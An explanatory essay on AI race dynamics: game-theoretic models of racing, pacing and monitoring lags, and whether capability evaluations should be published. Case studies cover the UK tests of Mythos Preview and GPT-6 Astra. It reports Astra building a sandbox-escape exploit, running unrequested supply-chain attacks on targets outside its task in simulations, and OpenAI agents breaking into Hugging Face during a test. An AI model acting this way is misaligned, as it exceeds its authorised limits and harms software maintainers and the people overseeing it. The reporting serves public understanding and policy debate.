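Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. To compete now, the laggard has to use technology at the limit of what it understands. If it catches up to level 2, it can deploy equally powerful technology at lower risk. Catching up can therefore make the laggard more careful, and the race is then safer when the players are at the same level than when one is behind.

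This happens only if the laggard is willing to gamble, which requires that it minds losing and that its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues show that, for suitable values of the other quantities, whether a gap or a tie is riskier depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of the weaker technology. If the product is high, a gap is riskier. If it is moderate, the laggard waits and a tie is riskier. If it is low enough, both players wait until they have mastered the technology, so neither situation carries any risk. These results describe the safest equilibrium, and real rivals may fail to coordinate on it.

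In this model, both players always know each other's level, so it doesn't compare publication with secrecy. But it complicates the idea that rivals who discover they are far apart will relax. A laggard with no realistic chance may give up, but a desperate one that is only moderately behind may take risks it wouldn't take if it were even with the leader. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

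An intermediate gap can also help prevent a race, according to *The IAEA Solution*. It considers agreements in which the laggard stays out of one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, such an agreement can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. The leader keeps its promise because the laggard threatens to start racing again if it doesn't.

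### How close are AI developers?

The leading AI companies appear to be close in capability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks each. OpenAI's o1 held it the longest of these, for 98 days.

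The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, but Epoch AI's count includes cases where a company's new model overtook one of its own, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook o1-mini and GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5. Any increase in the estimated score also counts as a new lead, however small. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The count therefore overstates how often one company overtakes another.

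The scores still show a close contest. In Epoch AI's data for June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. The best models from Google and Meta were six or seven points behind. On Artificial Analysis's index, the lead has since passed from Google to Anthropic.

The gap is larger between the leaders and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months, or 8 points on its index, behind the best closed models since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of about three months in October 2025. Open-weight models are further behind on some narrower tests. In October 2026, the top open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models. Open-weight models were also about seven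 months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. So news of the standings could affect developers differently. OpenAI and Anthropic would mostly learn that they are nearly level, while a developer seven months behind would learn that it has a lot of catching up to do.

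These lags can't be used directly in the model, because its unit of capability is the advantage a developer gains by giving up all its precautions. If full precautions delay a company by three months, a three-month lead is a gap of 1 and a one-month lead is a gap of about 0.33. With e = 0.9 and no luck, the leader takes full precautions in the first case but sets its safety level at only 0.37 in the second. If full precautions took only two weeks, a one-month lead would be more than enough for the leader to take them. None of these measures of progress shows how long precautions delay a developer.

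### How decisive is a lead in AI?

A close race is much less dangerous if a small lead brings little advantage. Nobody has measured how decisive a small lead would be in AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is difficult to quantify for any technology. As a rough guide, they suggest looking at how certain the competitors are about future progress.

The authors apply their model to the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials had a much better idea of what the project required. Secrecy and spending then increased, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project accounted for 0.4% of American GDP. The authors interpret this as a race that became more decisive and more dangerous as uncertainty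 fell. But these changes also took place during a world war, which the United States entered in December 1941, and the war would explain much of them without the model.

Several features of AI development suggest high decisiveness. New models often improve on earlier ones through methods that developers already understand, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a lead to matter most in that situation. A lead may also grow over time, as METR's findings about Anthropic suggest, because the developer with the best model has the best tool for building the next one. A small advantage in research systems could therefore become large enough within a year to settle the outcome.

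A small lead may also matter little. No company has turned a few weeks at the top of an index into a lasting advantage, and rivals have repeatedly caught up. Buyers do not always need the best model, either. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Being second is still very valuable when several good models can do the same work.

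Frequent changes at the top don't show whether decisiveness is high or low. Luck may play a large part in who produces the best model, which would suggest low decisiveness. Or the companies may be so evenly matched that small differences in effort change who leads, which is compatible with high decisiveness and would make the race more dangerous. Past changes in the lead also concerned sales and prestige, which companies can win again with the next model. If the prize is a system that can take over most AI research, there may be only one chance to win it, and the history of the leaderboards includes no such race.

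Decisiveness is also separate from the size of the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". Someone who believes that has a strong reason to hate losing, so the remark is relevant to enmity, but it doesn't show that a company a month ahead is likely to win.

Developers' beliefs about decisiveness may matter more than its true value, since they choose their precautions before they learn it. The model assumes that both rivals know m. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption in future work, because a state that thinks its rival sees the race as decisive might cut its own precautions even if it disagrees. A company could also cut precautions after seeing that a rival scored only slightly higher, even if such a small lead would not have mattered.

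## The view that rivals who can see each other can slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement "where they slow down and we slow down". The economists Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what would make such restraint possible.

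Fudenberg and Koh's models let rivals react to one another, unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model and Emery-Xu and colleagues' version of it. A firm can hold back on condition that its rival does the same, and return to full speed if the rival doesn't. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing.

### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms, each of which advances at the same fixed speed until it decides to stop, after which it can't restart. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster arrives, depends on how far the leading firm has got and falls to zero once both firms stop. A hazard of 0.1 a year means roughly a 10% chance of disaster within a year. After both firms stop, they keep earning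 from what they have already built.

Suppose two firms, A and B, can each see immediately when the other stops. If B has stopped, A should continue only while the percentage gain in profit from further progress exceeds the chance of a disaster that wipes out its profits. It would accept a 3% chance of disaster for 5% more profit, but not a 6% chance. For two equally advanced firms, the ceiling is the first point at which the chance of disaster equals the percentage gain in profit that a firm gets from advancing alone.

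If both firms reach the ceiling, A knows that if it stops, B will notice and have no reason to continue. A would rather stop there with B than continue, and B reasons the same way. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no firm goes past the ceiling in any equilibrium. The argument also works for more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows that the others will see it stop and face the same choice.

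Visibility limits how far rivals compete but doesn't end the competition, and the point where they stop may still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for shares of a prize, and the hazard grows by about half with each unit of progress. A firm without an active rival would stop after 1.9 units, but two competing firms can go on to a ceiling of about 3.5. The cumulative chance of disaster is 44% for the lone firm and 78% for the competitors, even though they can see each other perfectly.

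### When a stop takes time to notice

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The detection rate is ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. During the delay, the firm that stopped keeps losing profits to its rival and still faces the risk of disaster, because the rival is still developing.

If detecting a stop takes long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first against a rival that races until it sees a stop. It is then an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes, which instant detection would have ruled out. Equilibria in which both firms stop still exist.

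In another of the paper's examples, the hazard is 1, so disaster arrives after an average of one unit of time, taken here as a year. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if firms take at least 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. With a 15-year delay, the rival would notice a stop before disaster struck only one time in 16. A chance only slightly higher is enough to rule out endless racing, because the firms value a safe future at 10 times their current annual profit and an endless race at only 1.2 times. Less patient firms need faster detection, with the required rate rising in proportion to the rate at which they discount future profits.

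Once detection is fast enough, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, but they may go past the ceiling first. Each would prefer to stop second, because it would gain a small lead before learning that the other had stopped. Both may therefore hold out for a while, but the lead is at most what a firm can gain during the detection delay, and holding out harms both firms for as long as it lasts. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot is at most of order 1/ω, where ω is the speed of detection, so when detection is already fast, doubling its speed roughly halves the limit on the overshoot.

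### When a rival may never stop

So far, the model has assumed that each firm knows the other is rational, but a real company may worry that its rival would continue whatever anyone else did. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this by giving each firm some probability of being a "crazy" type that never stops. They assume that the firms have already reached the point where two rational firms would both prefer to stop. The outcome then depends on how much the firms trust each other.

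With low trust, every equilibrium is a race until disaster, because a firm that stops will probably get nothing in return. With medium trust, rational firms may all stop at the same moment, or they may race forever because neither will stop first. With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems likely enough to hold out, so an endless race between rational firms is unlikely. The chance of such a race shrinks with the square of the odds that a firm is rational, so if those odds are three times what high trust requires, the chance is at most one in nine.

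Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it can also prevent firms from stopping together. Suppose A and B expect each other to stop today. A could keep going until it sees that B has stopped, which would protect A if B turned out to be irrational and kept going. While A waits, it keeps running a risk that B has stopped running, but faster detection shortens that period and so makes waiting more attractive. B has the same incentive to wait, and if both wait for proof, neither stops.

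In the paper's example, if the odds that a rival is rational are 0.09 to 1 (a probability of about 8%), the firms can stop together when the average delay is more than 2.3 time units. When the delay is less than 0.56 units, a firm benefits from stopping first. Between those values, every equilibrium is a race until disaster, so cutting the delay from 3 units to 1 would remove the firms' only way of stopping.

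An 8% chance that a rival is rational is very low, and in this example the problem arises only when the chance is between about 7% and 12%. But the same formulas give a range of 78% to 87% if the discount rate and the hazard are both 1, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.9, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.5. The temptation to wait for proof could therefore matter among companies that trust each other fairly well, at least if they are impatient and stopping gains them little.

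### Choosing how fast to go

It would be odd to expect an AI company to stop permanently. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down, pause and restart whenever they like. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. The safety threshold, meaning how much capability the world can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is a hazard only while the leading firm is above the threshold, and pausing doesn't remove that hazard until the threshold catches up.

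Two firms that are level at the threshold can pace at speed g and run no risk, or race at speed 1 and move further and further above it. Each firm's profit grows at α times its own speed minus β times its rival's. When the hazard above the threshold is constant, what the firms do depends on two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β), upper cutoff = (1 − g)α.

Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace. A hazard below the lower cutoff is too small to outweigh this gain, so both race. If only one firm races, its profit grows faster by (1 − g)α. A hazard above the upper cutoff outweighs even this gain, so pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety lowers both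 cutoffs, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

Let α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, with a discount rate r of 3 and a hazard of 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. A firm's payoff, as a multiple of its current profit, is 1/(discount rate + hazard − profit growth rate). If both firms pace, there is no hazard and profits grow at 0.5, so each gets 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.400. The table gives the payoffs to A, then to B, if each firm had to choose one speed at the start and keep to it.

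| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| **A races** | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

With these payoffs, each firm would race whatever the other did, and both would end up with 0.345 instead of the 0.400 they would get if both paced. The two companies cutting their safety tests were in the same trap. It disappears if the firms can see each other and respond. When A starts racing, B races too, so A can't get the 0.417 that comes from racing alone. A can only choose between 0.400 from pacing and 0.345 from racing, so it paces.

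### Racing in secret

The threat to respond works only if B finds out in time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an AI model stays internal for a fixed monitoring lag, L, after the firm builds it. Only then does it become visible to the rival and start to affect profits and risk. A firm can therefore race in secret for that long, and it keeps the lead it gains even after its rival reacts.

In the example, A's payoff from breaking away works out to

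0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4L).

With no lag this is 0.345, and with a very long lag it approaches 0.417. It reaches 0.400, the payoff from pacing, when L is about 0.61, so pacing holds only up to that lag. The same calculation for other hazards shows that the longest lag the firms can tolerate depends heavily on how dangerous racing is.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
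|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Transparency about internal models therefore makes a difference only in the middle of this range, since at low hazards the firms would race even if they could see everything, and at high hazards a firm wouldn't benefit from racing even if nobody found out. A short lag never guarantees pacing, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium for every positive lag.

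The 0.61 is in the model's own units of time, not months. With a discount rate of 3, profit one unit from now is worth only 5% as much as profit today, and no company discounts next month's income that heavily. Longer units don't fit AI companies either. At an ordinary discount rate of 10% a year, one unit would be 30 years, and a firm racing against a rival that stood still would take 30 years to multiply its profit by seven. The example helps explain why long lags are harmful, but a regulator can't use it to decide how quickly companies should disclose new models.

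### Capability levels and conduct

With disclosure in Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm learns what its rival is doing while there is still time to respond, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers learn each other's capability levels before they make any choices.

News that two rivals are nearly level can therefore be alarming in one model and reassuring in another. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose once whether to race or pause. They find that states are most likely to race when they are nearly level, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide who wins. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, being level allows firms to pace side by side. A firm that is ahead has to wait for the other to catch up first, and it may prefer to race if safety is too far behind.

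Rivals don't always need to observe each other to hold back. Roussel and colleagues assume in their model that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause without any threat of retaliation. If they think it would be somewhat less bad, each prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race but fears that the other will take advantage of its pause. Evidence of what the other state is doing would then be useful, but the model has no second move in which a state could act on it.

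A promise to slow down is unlikely to hold when companies can't respond to a rival that breaks it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three companies that each choose a fixed share of computing power for capability research. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the most dangerous period lasts 18 months if they race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule binding all three would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. A voluntary pledge to follow the same rule fails because each company would gain by speeding up again. But the companies in this model can't watch one another and retaliate, so the result doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Koh's.

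The same paper finds that another kind of publication, of research methods rather than scores, would slow the race. If all three companies published their research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. If they published after a delay, each would keep a head start for that long, and part of the race would return.

### Does a score reveal conduct?

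A single score mainly shows how capable a finished model is. It doesn't show whether the developer is now working at full speed, at half speed or not at all. Two scores from different dates give a rough idea of how fast the developer was progressing between them, and a longer series, such as Epoch AI's index, gives a better one.

Scores are much better evidence that a developer has continued work than that it has stopped. A large improvement strongly suggests continued work, but a company that has paused publishes no new scores, and neither does one halfway through training its largest model. *Racing to Ruin* also treats a rival's silence as ambiguous. Emphasis on published results could leave a developer that had stopped with no good way to prove it.

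The timing of publication is a bigger problem. System cards usually come out when a model is released, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* release ends the lag whether or not anyone publishes a score. Publication therefore shortens the lag only if it covers models that are still internal. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator embedded in the company.

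METR's study of Anthropic comes closest to this among the assessments described so far, because it used scores for internal models and reported a rate of progress. But in theoretical models of the race, a firm simply chooses its speed, whereas METR traced most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI's help with research. To tell whether Anthropic was holding back, a rival would also need to know how the company was using its computing power.

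Rivals also need to know each other's capability levels to interpret each other's conduct. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, when the leader is waiting for the follower to catch up, the follower is supposed to go at full speed. Its rapid progress is a breach only if the firms are already level. Someone who saw the follower's speed but not its level could mistake the agreed behaviour for cheating.

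In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities and having developers pause together when a model fails. Publishing the result, or at least sharing it with the other developers, would let them all know when to pause, but they would need some other way to check that the others had done so.

### Where the argument is weak

Pacing is hardest to achieve when the firms think the danger is small compared with their profits, even if the danger is large. In the numerical example, a hazard of 0.4 is below the lower cutoff, so both firms race forever. Disaster is then certain eventually, and it arrives after 2.5 time units on average. The firms accept this because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account.

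In the models, both firms also know the hazard and agree on it. Real AI developers disagree widely about how dangerous their systems are, and a single sceptic can prevent pacing. If A believed the hazard was 0.9 and B believed it was 0.4, B would expect to get 0.417 from a race that A joined immediately and 0.400 from pacing, so B would race even under perfect transparency. Publishing the results of dangerous capability evaluations might help by bringing developers' beliefs about the hazard closer together, an effect the models don't include.

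The results on delay, trust and hidden models cover only two firms, and trust is harder with more firms. If a company has four rivals and thinks each has a 90% chance of being willing to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all four are willing is only 66%. Companies in other countries add to the number of rivals.

Under the simplest rule that sustains pacing, both firms race forever once either departs from the agreed speed. This works if they can measure speed exactly, but small differences in benchmark scores, like some of those on Epoch AI's index, may be noise. One lucky test result could look like a breach and set off the race the rule was meant to prevent. A more forgiving rule would tolerate small jumps, but a firm could then cheat a little at a time.

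The result also depends on the kind of danger the technology poses. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that the risk ends when both firms stop. If existing systems remained risky after development ended, stopping would reduce the risk by less. Fudenberg and Koh explain that in this case even a severe risk wouldn't lead the firms to stop if it were constant, because they would face it either way. They add that the ceiling no longer applies if firms can restart after stopping, since threats to resume could support either earlier stops or longer races.

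### The calls for pacing in 2026

Some of these ideas have entered the industry's public debate. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement didn't call for a pause.

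The statement's reasoning is close to Fudenberg and Koh's. As quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, the signatories say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They want to build on existing work to monitor the release of new models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, monitoring releases isn't enough when the lag before release is long, so the new tools would have to monitor what happens inside the companies.

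Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing regardless of what the others do. This description fits the table of fixed choices above, but whether it fits the companies depends on how soon they would notice a rival speeding up and whether they could respond.

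Amodei went further in September. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he called for slower capability development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with the essay and the July statement, and ask when profit-seeking firms could slow development without government intervention. They report that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that critics warn intervention could mainly protect established companies' profits.

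In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws also called on the companies to work together, arguing that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

These endorsements might increase trust, which matters a great deal in *Racing to Ruin*. But they are weak evidence about what a company would do, because a leader who never intended to slow down would also benefit from persuading rivals to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments have to lay the groundwork for cooperation before they need to slow down, because by then it may be too late to coordinate. A company could give its rivals better evidence by letting them confirm that a large training run had stopped.

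## The view that governments and the public need the results

The models described so far contain only competitors, but most people who could use a capability assessment don't compete with AI developers. They include ministers, hospital IT staff, journalists, outside scientists and the volunteers who maintain free software. Supporters of publication think what these people can do with a result matters more than how rival developers react to it.

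METR publishes its research because decision-makers might not see danger coming, or might see it and fail to coordinate. Events could also move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger is obvious. METR therefore wants the world to have early warnings backed by evidence, and ways to verify what developers are doing to reduce risk.

In its first two years, the UK AI Security Institute tested over 30 advanced models and shared the results mainly inside government and with AI companies. It published its first trends report in December 2025. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the public needed evidence to cope with rapid progress in AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives reasons for publication that include trust, public understanding, responsible debate and a wish to highlight the institute's own technical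 work.

Those two years are an example of the confidential alternative. In 2024, the institute tested the first model to outscore people with biology PhDs on its biology questions, but the trends report came out at least 11 months later. In the meantime, outsiders could test released models themselves, but they couldn't repeat this test because the institute had written the questions privately.

### Who learns most from a result?

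People who build language models work with them every day and have a good idea of what they can do, but a minister or a hospital manager usually doesn't. Publishing assessments should therefore change outsiders' beliefs more than developers', and do more to increase support for precautions than to speed up development.

Supporters give other reasons to expect publication to speed up development only slightly. The leading developers are already pushing so hard that they run short of chips and trained researchers, so extra enthusiasm adds little. Progress also depends on hardware, funding and research ideas, which limits the effect of any single influence. Government action, by contrast, depends heavily on whether people agree about what AI can do.

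Some supporters also argue that slower progress later would partly offset a speed-up now, because developers who make the easy improvements today have fewer left to make. Suppose publication brings development forward by 10 days this year, and slower progress later recovers 5. If each later day is worth twice as much for safety, because researchers can study more powerful systems and governments are paying more attention, the gain equals the loss, though nobody has measured either.

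Even if the figures were right, this argument would address only the speed of development. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the harm comes from developers cutting precautions, and slower progress later doesn't undo a disaster. The argument about who learns most is stronger, though it applies better to released models than to internal ones, which rivals can't try.

### How publication could reduce harm

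A government that learns about a dangerous AI capability before anyone misuses it has time to prepare. Testing provides this early warning. A government with its own testers doesn't need the results to be published, but other governments often do.

Defenders, such as the people who run computer networks, can use a warning to fix weak systems before attackers have the new tools. Publishing the warning reaches defenders whom officials wouldn't know to contact. But if a test uncovers a particular flaw in a browser, it is better to tell the browser's maker privately, because publishing the flaw would help attackers until it was fixed.

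Published results also let people check what companies claim. A developer might exaggerate a model's abilities to attract customers, or understate them to avoid regulation. An outside evaluator can discover this, but customers and voters will go on believing the company unless the evaluator publishes the findings.

Public debate needs evidence that everyone can cite. A legislator may be convinced by confidential evidence but can't use it to persuade colleagues or voters. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the trends report as a way to bring data to a discussion that had often been driven by speculation.

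Publication can also put pressure on developers to keep their commitments. If a company has promised to add certain safeguards once its models reach a certain level, it can break the promise unnoticed when nobody outside knows that a model has reached that level. However, a company that expects to have to publish bad news may test less thoroughly. The pressure works best when the company can't choose which tests to run.

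Some of the largest benefits of assessment may not require publishing the results. The AI Security Institute found techniques that overrode the safeguards of every system it tested, and it works with developers to improve those safeguards. The expert time needed to find such a technique for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. If the institute's advice contributed to this increase, it did so without being published. Publishing the techniques would have made the models easier to misuse.

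### The British tests of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The company had a commercial interest in being known for powerful models, so outsiders had good reason to want an independent assessment.

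The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave governments and the public an assessment of the model's hacking ability. The model completed 73% of the institute's expert-level tasks, which required it to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

The institute also gave the model a simulated company network to attack. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to do it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

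The network had no active defenders, however, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The journalist Tom Quinn cited this uncertainty when he questioned whether the model was as great a threat as Anthropic claimed.

Anthropic and the institute both knew about the model's abilities before the public did. A confidential report would have served British officials equally well, but it would have left everyone else to choose between Anthropic's account and the sceptics'. The public had a check on Anthropic's claim only because the institute published its test results.

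The institute soon published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 too. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The Mythos Preview figure is lower than the earlier 73%, so the institute probably used different tasks or settings. GPT-5.5 took over the simulated network in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between 2 and 3 successes means very little.

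This second report warned defenders that they faced more than one company's model. It also showed two competitors that they were nearly level, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, that knowledge leads developers to take risks. The institute could have given the warning without this comparison by announcing that models from two companies had taken over the network and withholding their scores.

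### The letters to British businesses

On 15 April, two British ministers cited the Mythos result in an open letter to business leaders. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, wrote that the institute had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before, and that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. At the new rate, capabilities would grow 8-fold in a year, rather than about 2.8-fold.

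Six days later, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, told operators of essential services to assess the risks from frontier models and take appropriate action. Its letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), linked to the institute's published evaluation.

The ministers could have learned the result without publication, because the institute is part of Kendall's department and its purpose, according to the AI Security Institute's *About*, is to inform governments. Ofcom could also have asked for a private briefing. But neither the ministers nor Ofcom could pass the warning on without revealing at least the institute's general conclusion. A letter to every business in the country makes that conclusion public, even if the test report stays secret.

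It is less clear how much detail the warning needed. Kendall and Jarvis asked businesses to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for official alerts. They acknowledged that they would recommend the same measures against ordinary cyber threats. A business could follow this advice without knowing that a model had completed 22 of 32 steps.

The full evaluation was more useful to readers who wanted to check the government's account. Kendall and Jarvis had written "substantially", while Black called Mythos Preview "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting vulnerabilities. Each description fits part of the evidence, since the institute had found continued improvement on tasks that test one skill at a time and significant improvement on attacks with many steps. Neither letter mentioned the institute's doubts about well-defended systems,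 which would matter to a company with good defences.

Readers had less evidence for the four-month figure. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend, but it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The institute published its own article on this in May, weeks after the ministers had used the figure.

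The letters are good evidence that a published assessment can lead to government action within two weeks, but they aren't evidence that businesses became safer, which would require information on whether the recipients changed anything.

### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" on the company's cybersecurity scale. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls.

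On 18 August, OpenAI said it had also halted part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then explained why the company had concluded that the model was Critical. Among other things, Astra had built an attack that escaped a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

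OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI said the safeguards had to prevent malicious people from using Astra for attacks and prevent Astra from taking unauthorised actions.

OpenAI's pauses in some of its work are weak evidence that publication makes developers more careful. Its tests gave it a reason to pause, but its managers could have done so without telling anyone. OpenAI also had other reasons. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test, and it was already revising its safety rules.

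Publication made it easier to hold OpenAI to its commitments. Once the company had said Astra was Critical, outsiders could ask whether the safeguards met OpenAI's own standard for that level. Publication also gave defenders almost four weeks to prepare before the release. A confidential report to a government could have put some of the same pressure on the company, but only if officials were willing and able to use the report.

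The UK institute published results from its tests of a pre-release version of Astra on 28 September. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the model sometimes carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people build into their own systems. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assigned task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported that this happened in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were entirely simulated.

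Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports more reassuring results from another simulation. Across 54,218 tasks, the simulation recorded 34 cases of seriously problematic behaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. The two findings are compatible, because a model can behave better in most settings and worse in an unusual one. But someone who saw only the second finding could wrongly conclude that Astra was safer than Sol in every respect.

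The supply-chain result mattered most to the maintainers of open-source code, which many companies depend on. Socket sells software security tools, so it has a commercial interest in alarming maintainers, but the result is still relevant to their work. Many maintainers are volunteers with no link to any government. OpenAI and the institute could discuss the result privately, but they had no practical way to brief all the maintainers in confidence.

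OpenAI also revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) after publishing it. The change log records that on 9 September, six days after the release, the company expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests and added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. OpenAI didn't say whether outside criticism had led to the change, but readers could see that the company had qualified its earlier claims.

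### Could officials simply be told in private?

Someone who fears a race could accept most of this and still prefer that governments get the results confidentially. Officials could then regulate developers and warn businesses without telling every developer how close its rivals are. The UK institute's first two years suggest that this can work for a government with its own expert testers and good access to companies.

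It works less well for officials without such access. After the attack on Hugging Face, US senators had to ask OpenAI for basic facts. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Another senator's letter, reproduced by Capitol Releases (2026), relied on an OpenAI employee quoted in a magazine for the claim that related incidents had been happening for some time. It also asked whether OpenAI had restricted what outside investigators could see.

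Common Dreams quotes two experts who say that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined this one had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents. Such a body would make confidential reporting much more useful. Until it exists, a promise to tell officials privately depends largely on the company's cooperation.

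Private briefings do take place. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* announced an hour-long session for senators in September with three speakers, including METR's Ajeya Cotra. But an outside expert can tell senators only what companies have let her learn and repeat. METR's *Updates* lists written testimony on the incident that METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted to the Senate two weeks later.

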